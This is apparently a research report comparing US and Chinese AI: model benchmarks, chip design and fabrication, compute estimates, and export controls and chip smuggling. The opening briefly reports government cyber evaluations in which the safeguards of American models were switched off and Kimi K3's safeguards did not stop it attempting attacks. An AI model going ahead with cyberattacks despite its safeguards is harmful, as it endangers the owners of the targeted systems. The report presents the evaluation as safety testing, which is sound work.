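UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and their overall cyber score for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Still, K3 ranked third in the world on everyday tasks but much lower on these cyber tests. One guess, relayed by thezvi, is that Moonshot trained K3 partly on American models' answers, and those models refuse to answer questions about hacking.

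### Hidden models, chosen tests and cost

All these comparisons date a model from its release or announcement. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Counting from then would lengthen the forward-looking gap to about ten months, though scaling01 says the February version may not have been the same. In July, scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding them back, partly because of legal uncertainty. Both models were out by September. Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before releasing it, but scaling01 thinks American companies test longer for safety, which could mean the comparisons understate their lead by another month.

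Developers can also tune a model to the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included nothing on hacking, biology or very long documents, and very little mathematics. Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the comparison, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to benchmarks in a way that made it somewhat worse at other tasks.

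K3 also did better than expected on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology, and beat GPT-5.5 on it, which weakens that suspicion. Benchmarks have also become harder to game, and a model cannot do well on dozens of them without being good. But K3 may owe some of its standing to its later training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, tried to isolate the gains from K3's initial training on text and judged that K3 was about eight months behind in that respect.

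Scores also don't measure what a model costs to run, which affects how much work a country can get out of its chips. K3 is not as cheap as Chinese models are usually thought to be. Axios reported that it cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, and Moonshot does charge less for a given amount of text, but K3 tends to use a lot of text to reach an answer, and Moonshot ran all its published tests at the highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task, much less than Fable 5 at $2.75 but only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which is only about a point below K3 on the ECI, cost $0.21.

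Other Chinese models are better value. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model of similar ability with the closest cost, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, Digital Watch reports.

### The autumn releases

No other Chinese model overtook K3 on the ECI in August, though Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came within a point of it and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro within about two. On 1 September, China's best score was still K3's, which American models had passed six to seven months earlier. A follower's lag grows between its releases and drops when the next one arrives, which is partly why each strong Chinese model prompts claims that the US lead has vanished.

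In September, two newer US models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, shared first place on the new version of the Intelligence Index with 53 points, three more than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis still ranked GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as the best open-weight models, ahead of a smaller version of GLM-5.3 that scored 42. In November, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, while Google was releasing its Gemini 4 models in quick succession.

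China's newest models are harder to compare with US ones. In late October, Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi that is better at coding and financial research, and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Z.ai followed on 23 November with GLM-5.4, its first model to run some of its layers several times, which deepens the network without adding parameters. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, gave it his usual test of drawing a pelican on a bicycle and found the result about as good as GLM-5.3's, but this test is a poor measure of general ability. Epoch AI's September data predate both models, so they don't show whether either has reached the level of Mythos Preview.

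Z.ai is withholding GLM-5.4's weights until it has made the model safer, and it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because that model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If Chinese companies keep holding back weights, the lag of open-weight models will no longer be a good guide to China's lag.

The K3 figures give rough limits for China's lag in early December 2026. If China's two autumn models kept pace with US models as well as K3 did, China was again about five months behind when they came out. If neither improved on K3 at all, which is unlikely, the lag in general ability has grown to nine or ten months. China's released models are most likely five to eight months behind, and further behind in hacking.

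## How large is the chip advantage, and can China close it?

China trails the US by months in AI models but by years in chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

Making an AI chip takes several companies. A company such as Nvidia, Google or Amazon designs the circuits. TSMC prints them onto discs of silicon called wafers, using lithography machines from ASML, and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. The dies then go into a package with stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Chinese companies are working on all of these steps, and memory currently holds them back the most.

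### Design

Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, nearly seven times as many as Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects the gap to widen to about 17.5-fold in 2027 as Nvidia moves to newer designs. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations. Even so, it probably won't come close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024, until the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, which puts it about four years behind.

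Nvidia's past pace gives a similar answer. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit performance of its data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. In late 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, put Nvidia's best chip at about five times the power of Huawei's. At Nvidia's usual pace, a fivefold gain takes a little over three years.

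Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from memory. Bandwidth matters most for running models, because a chip generating text has to read the model's weights repeatedly. One version of the Ascend 950 has half the bandwidth of the B300 and may cost half as much, so the two could be equal on bandwidth per dollar.

Nvidia's software is also years ahead. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could catch up faster in software than in hardware, because Chinese labs are short of chips and so have good reason to help Huawei find and fix problems.

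Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other designers on both sides. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, most of it in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon also design AI chips, but Huawei accounts for about three quarters of the computing power that Chinese designers have supplied.

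### Fabrication

SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, manufactures Huawei's chips. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. The Substrate's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese processor fabrication three to five years behind TSMC. Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold density advantage to last until at least 2030, since both companies are improving.

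SMIC probably has enough capacity for Huawei's present needs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies.

But many of those dies may not work. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, a process in which 70% of phone chips work would yield only 12% working dies if each die were about six times larger. This is probably why Huawei cut the area of each Ascend die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. SMIC has also made fewer Ascend dies than Huawei's sales suggest since, by McGuire's account, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of them in 2023 and 2024.

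Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits with "LogicFolding", which stacks layers of circuits. Chinese firms have long experience of packaging chips, and export controls don't cover much of the equipment needed. Huawei is trying the technique on phone chips first, because they are small and stay cool. Its first AI chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack circuits made on a much denser process.

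### Lithography

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask to print a circuit on a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure.

SMIC therefore uses the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which prints smaller features by sending light through water instead of air. By exposing the same layer of a chip several times, SMIC can make chips about as advanced as those TSMC first produced in 2018, but the extra exposures slow production and raise costs. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

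Reuters reported in July 2026 that Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese state-owned company, had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines (Potkin, 2026). The plan was to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) notes that ASML makes 130 a year. Potkin's source said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

Aishengna has absorbed engineers from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yuliangsheng's machine depends on lenses from the German company Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML. Such a machine gives China some protection if the Dutch stop selling or servicing DUV tools, but China can't build it in large numbers until it can make the lenses itself.

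China is much further from producing its own EUV machines. A state-backed team finished a prototype in early 2025, partly from second-hand ASML components. When Reuters reported on it that December, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. A Chinese start-up has also shown a 15-watt EUV light source with 90% domestic components, but it is years from practical use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

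The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated China's progress in lithography from the time ASML took to make similar advances. It judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype roughly matched ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took eight more years to build a machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC took 11 to produce such chips commercially with immersion DUV. At the same pace, China would have such a machine in 2033 and commercial production in 2036. A similar calculation for EUV gives 2037 to 2039, and one that starts from the launch of China's EUV programme gives 2038 to 2044.

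The bank UBS is more optimistic about DUV, expecting high-volume production in two to five years, but it expects no Chinese EUV machine within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The two DUV forecasts can both be right, because China could make many machines that are good enough for older chips before any could make 7-nanometre chips reliably.

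China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML engineers, and can take imported machines apart. But ASML had Zeiss and other suppliers that already led the world, and it had TSMC, Intel and Samsung to test its machines. Chinese chipmakers have mostly avoided domestic lithography tools, so orders from SMIC would be better evidence of progress than another prototype.

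### Memory

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. The Substrate puts CXMT, China's main producer, three to four years behind the leaders, and Epoch AI considers Chinese HBM two generations behind. *Escape Velocity*, by the market-research firm Futurum, puts the gap at one generation, because in 2026 CXMT is shipping rough equivalents of what SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024.

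Quantity is the more urgent problem. Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Because of the shortage, half of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will probably make this year are designed to use slower memory that CXMT can supply in volume.

Without foreign memory, Huawei's 2026 output of processing power would be about 1/200 of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and that its chips provide 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte (73 × 2.7 ≈ 197). By 2028, CXMT's expansion should cut Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times, but Nvidia's newer chips will raise its advantage in processing power per gigabyte to nine times (11 × 9 = 99). Even with this rapid progress in memory, China would have only about 1% of Nvidia's output.

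Smuggling wouldn't change this very much. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could supply, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production in 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18% as much computing power that year as Nvidia will in 2028.

### Where the 4% and 2% come from

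Anthropic wrote that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures match McGuire's study, which multiplied the computing power of each chip on the two companies' published roadmaps by an estimate of how many they would make. They come from the scenario most favourable to Huawei, in which it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Under McGuire's median assumptions, Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is below 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

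Epoch AI's newer estimate supports the figure for 2026 using a different method. Epoch AI calculated how many chips Huawei could build from each source of memory, including the stockpile and smuggled parts, and got a total of 1.5 million, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. It then converted both totals into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same processing power. Huawei's total is 880,000, which is 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the upper end of Epoch AI's margin of error, it would be only 6%.

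These percentages compare theoretical processing power. Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice because of its software. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028, about three times the percentage for processing power.

### How much compute does China have?

China has more compute than its chip factories can supply, because its companies also import chips and rent chips located abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every source of compute it identified, using sales data where available and simulations otherwise.

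| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's AI compute and a fifth of what the five largest American owners have. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated the total from how much compute China's AI industry seems to need and also got 2.8 million, though it warns that both estimates could be wrong and agree by coincidence. The figures for rented and smuggled chips are the least reliable. News of a single smuggling case raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

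Other estimates of China's share differ mainly in what they count. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025 and the five American giants over 70%, according to Epoch AI's chip-owners data, which exclude smuggled and rented chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, a ratio of only about three to one. That count treats weak and strong chips as equal, and CSIS notes that the gap in compute is larger.

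China had 788 exaflops of computing capacity in June 2025, according to official Chinese data cited in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025). That equals about 800,000 H100s at the same precision. The research firm IDC expected China's total to grow 2.7-fold between the end of 2025 and 2028, while Nvidia's annual output is likely to more than quadruple between 2026 and 2028.

Anthropic attributes the elevenfold American advantage under stricter controls to "one study", which it doesn't name. The ratio is plausible, because without rented and smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's total for China falls to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the five American companies own at least ten times that. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated an advantage of 21 to 49 times if the United States exported no AI chips to China and stopped all smuggling. But IFP counted only chips made in 2026, and the older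 chips China already has would keep the overall ratio lower.

### Electricity, clusters and money

China has plenty of cheap electricity, which partly makes up for inefficient chips but can't make up for a shortage of them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites Epoch AI data that put China's share of world AI compute at about 11% when measured by power use. That is roughly twice its share of processing power, so China's chips need about twice as much electricity as the world average for the same work. In the United States, permits and grid connections can delay new data centres for years, and chips add nothing to the American lead until they have power.

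Huawei also compensates by linking more chips together. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips so that all can exchange data at full speed. Huawei already sells a system with 384 chips and plans to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In the larger system, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. The design suits the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese labs favour relatively well, because their parts can be spread over many weak chips and most messages between those parts are tiny. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the larger system performs as a whole, and McGuire estimates that it could build only about 600 of these systems by 2027, even with high chip production.

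American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips. Chan also mentions limited capital. China's state money is most useful for building what the country can't buy. The third phase of its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its targets. A state fund can finance losses for many years, but American spending relies more on investors who expect a return, so it could fall quickly if they lost confidence.

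China could also concentrate its compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China controls 15% of world compute and puts two thirds of it into one national project. That project would have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20% for the leading American company, a much smaller gap than the one between the two countries' totals. So far, though, China's compute is still divided among competing companies.

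### Converting compute into months

A simple model shows roughly how much of a lead in time a given advantage in compute should bring. It is only an illustration. Suppose the leader's compute grows *g*-fold a year and better methods make each unit of compute *a* times as effective each year. The follower has 1/*r* as much compute and learns new methods *d* years late. Its effective compute today equals what the leader had some time ago, and the backward-looking gap in years is:

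gap = (ln *r* + *d* ln *a*) / ln(*g* × *a*)

The numerator measures how far behind the follower is, and the denominator measures how fast the leader moves in a year. With *r* = 11, *g* = 4, *a* = 3 and no delay in learning methods, the gap is ln 11 / ln 12 years, or about 12 months. With *r* = 3, the gap is about five months.

The largest training runs have recently grown fourfold a year, but they can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. The table shows the gap at both growth rates, keeping *a* at three, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and *d* at zero.

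| Leader's advantage in compute (*r*) | Example | Gap if *g* = 4 | Gap if *g* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Top US company against a single Chinese national project | 3 months | 5 months |
| 3 | Number of AI chips in each country | 5 months | 7 months |
| 5 | Five US giants against all the compute China can use | 8 months | 10 months |
| 11 | Anthropic's figure for stricter controls | 12 months | 16 months |
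| 25 | Nvidia's 2026 output against Huawei's | 16 months | 21 months |
| 100 | The same in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM | 22 months | 30 months |

The gap grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, *r*, so even a large increase in *r* adds only a few months. Doubling it from 11-fold to 22-fold adds three or four. An 11-fold advantage would just about reach the low end of Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months. Reaching the high end would take a 40-fold advantage if compute grows 2.1-fold a year, and a 144-fold advantage if it grows fourfold.

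China's present compute implies a gap of eight to ten months, but its released AI models are most likely five to eight months behind. Chinese labs seem to be getting more out of their compute than the model predicts. One likely reason is distillation from American AI models, which the model doesn't include. Slow access to American methods can't explain the difference, because a six-month delay would add about three months to the predicted gap.

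It also treats each country as a single lab that uses the same share of its chips for training. American companies serve far more paying customers, which may leave them with a smaller share for research. And it treats methods and compute as independent, although more compute speeds up the search for better methods.

The least realistic assumption is that *r* stays the same. Most of the compute available to China today comes from foreign chips, and its own factories will supply only a small fraction of what Nvidia makes until at least 2030. If China lost access to foreign chips, *r* would rise each year and the gap would grow with it, perhaps to a year and a half by the end of the decade. To close the gap with its own chips, China would have to solve its problems in both memory and lithography, and it is forecast to solve the lithography problems in the 2030s.

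## How well have export controls worked?

Four years after the United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China, foreign chips still supply about two thirds of the compute that Chinese companies use. Chinese companies bought some of these chips before the rules covered them, got others through smugglers, and rent the rest in other countries. Renting was mostly legal until the United States restricted it in November 2026.

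### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Sellers must apply for a licence to export a controlled chip, and BIS has usually reviewed applications for China's best-known purchases with a presumption of denial.

The first broad controls on AI chips, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia responded by slowing only the data exchange and sold China the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the chips they replaced. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but very fast memory. As a result, the H20 is arguably better than the more powerful H100 at running models, though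 much worse at training them.

The table shows ChinaTalk's estimates of how many Nvidia chips China bought legally under each set of rules.

| Chip | Legal to sell to China until | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

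The H800 did the most to undermine the controls. DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that convinced many people in early 2025 that the controls had failed. But the rules did not cover those chips when Nvidia sold them, so the two models are better evidence of how BIS drafted its first rule than of whether China can do without American chips.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and extended them to high-bandwidth memory. A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and it also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, the Trump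 administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump's chip policy has also changed several times. In April 2025, his administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license exports of the much stronger H200 by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An independent laboratory has to test each shipment, and the seller has to list any remote users from China and several other countries. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that policy changes of this kind could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.5-fold. In April 2026, however, ChinaTalk found China's H200 orders still "in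 regulatory limbo" and left them out of its count.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers, rather than their Chinese customers, need a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers data centres that provide it to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

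"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of the chips in a large data centre. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

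Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to more chips. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. The exemption may be hard to police, since chips that choose videos for users can also train a language model.

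The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Chip factories and packaging firms face stricter checks on customers, which should make it harder for Huawei to trick TSMC into making its dies again. Washington may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

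Chips in American data centres may remain a gap in the controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few ways to control who rents them. Congress could change that by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote access to a chip like exporting it. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it was still with the Senate in August.

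Members of Congress have also tried to tighten the controls through the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. In *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, Wen (2026) reported in mid-November that members wanted to include several export-control measures. None had become law by early December. The new rule might not last, given how often the policy has changed. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) expects the rule's future to depend on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January.

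### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Large-scale smuggling usually starts with a legitimate sale. A company outside China orders servers, claims it will use them itself, and passes them to brokers who ship them to China. Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them openly, because Chinese law doesn't forbid it. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found dozens of sellers in 2024, some of whom handled orders for hundreds of chips.

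The largest known chip diversion case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors allege that several of its employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company. According to the indictment, most of the front company's orders went to China, but the only amount it specifies is $510 million worth in April and May 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the full $2.5 billion of servers amounts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

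Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute located there. Its first method added up the known cases, discounted them for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all diversion. This gave 530,000. Its second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sold, and gave 700,000. The assumed detection rate affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, so its range for the total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

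Other estimates are compatible with this. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because ChinaTalk assumes fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's latest.

Trade statistics also provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on known cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. Some of these servers may be from the known cases.

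The controls hinder even buyers who succeed in smuggling chips. Smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia won't service them if they fail, which is a serious problem in a cluster of thousands of chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese company could usually use the same chips legally by renting them in another country. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, a requirement that BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. The rules treated this as a service, not an export, unless the customer was on a US blacklist or hid its identity.

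The US government may have left this route open on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment suggests three benefits: American cloud companies kept their customers, US officials could see some of what Chinese companies were doing, and the government could still threaten to close the route.

Chinese companies made heavy use of computing power rented abroad. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* cites people in the data-centre business who say that many now train their models abroad and run them at home, since weaker chips are good enough for running them. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of training on a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. BIS reportedly began investigating such rentals within weeks. In the Malaysian state of Johor, where ByteDance has access to a large Oracle cluster, customers had contracted for less than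 400 megawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and have since contracted for more than 2,300.

These accounts contradict ChinaTalk's view that Chinese labs probably can't use foreign data centres for large-scale training because they are too far away. Distance matters little for training, since the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers, and none would say. It estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents, or 36% of all the compute China can use. Garcia Herrero cites a lower IFP estimate of 23% for 2026, which could have reached 32% in 2027. About two thirds of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data-centre capacity now running in Singapore, Malaysia,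 Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, or 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese.

### Are Chinese labs short of compute?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. Since then, several Chinese labs have rationed their services. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in the summer of 2026 as its servers neared capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. In November, DeepSeek imposed daily caps on non-paying users, limited the length of their messages and stopped allowing very long conversations (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). But any company with a popular free service might ration it, so these cases are better evidence of a shortage than of its cause.

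The new rule has begun to affect chip supply. Nvidia told its partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% in a few weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. This is consistent with Chinese tenants leaving, although the fall in AI companies' share prices that autumn may also have reduced demand.

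The most direct evidence about models comes from anonymous sources familiar with the labs, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, in November. American labs' safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

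If each Moonshot release took twice as long but brought the same improvement as before, the company would progress at half its former speed, and its lag behind the American frontier would grow by about six months a year. After one year, a lag of five to eight months would become 11 to 14 months, close to the lower end of Anthropic's target. However, Moonshot might make larger improvements in each release with more time, and it may get some licences or find other chips.

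The immediate effect on China as a whole should be smaller. Without its rented chips, China would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million, and the United States would have about eight times as much compute as China, up from about five times. In the simple model that converts compute into months, this adds two or three months to the gap. That estimate is probably too low, because Chinese companies rent chips mainly to train models, and training needs their best chips.

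### Why controls act slowly

Even a ban on chip sales that works perfectly affects new AI models only after a delay, because chips already sold keep working for years and labs need time to plan, train and test a model. Nvidia could not sell H800s to China after October 2023. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on H800s, and Chinese labs can still use those chips today.

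Old chips lose importance because the total supply is growing so quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that China has an eighth of the world's compute, that the world total grows at the same rate, and that China keeps its existing chips but adds none. Its share would fall to a twentieth after one year and a fiftieth after two, and American labs would be training models on a far larger scale than China could.

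China has not yet faced export controls without large gaps. It could buy H800s until late 2023 and H20s until 2025, and it could rent Nvidia's best chips until last month. We therefore can't judge from Kimi K3's strong results in July 2026 how well a Chinese lab would do under tighter controls. Existing customers can keep renting chips until at least February 2027 and can finish training models they have already started, so the rental rule's main effect on released models will probably not appear before the second half of 2027. If an American company reaches AGI before then, the rule will have had little effect on who got there first.

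### Do controls backfire?

Critics argue that export controls make China a stronger competitor in the long run. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which then has more money to improve its chips. And if Chinese labs have little compute, they have to find ways to do more with it.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on how developers responded, based on counts of "forks", the copies that programmers make of public software projects to modify them. Around major US policy events, including new export controls, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 a week for the average project with links to China and by 0.012 for the average American one. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them more cheaply.

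The rise in forks is small, at one extra copy of each Chinese project every seven weeks. The study also can't isolate the effect of the controls, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first ones and its success gave Chinese researchers good reason to work on cheap language models even without them. Jin and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with an effect.

The timing also weakens the case that export controls drive China's push for self-reliance in chips. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, and technological self-reliance was already a priority in the five-year plan that began in 2016. If American policy drove this effort, China should have relaxed it when Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025. Instead, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. This is only a rough test, because Chinese leaders may have concluded from earlier controls that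 they couldn't rely on American suppliers, in which case lifting the controls now would not undo the effect.

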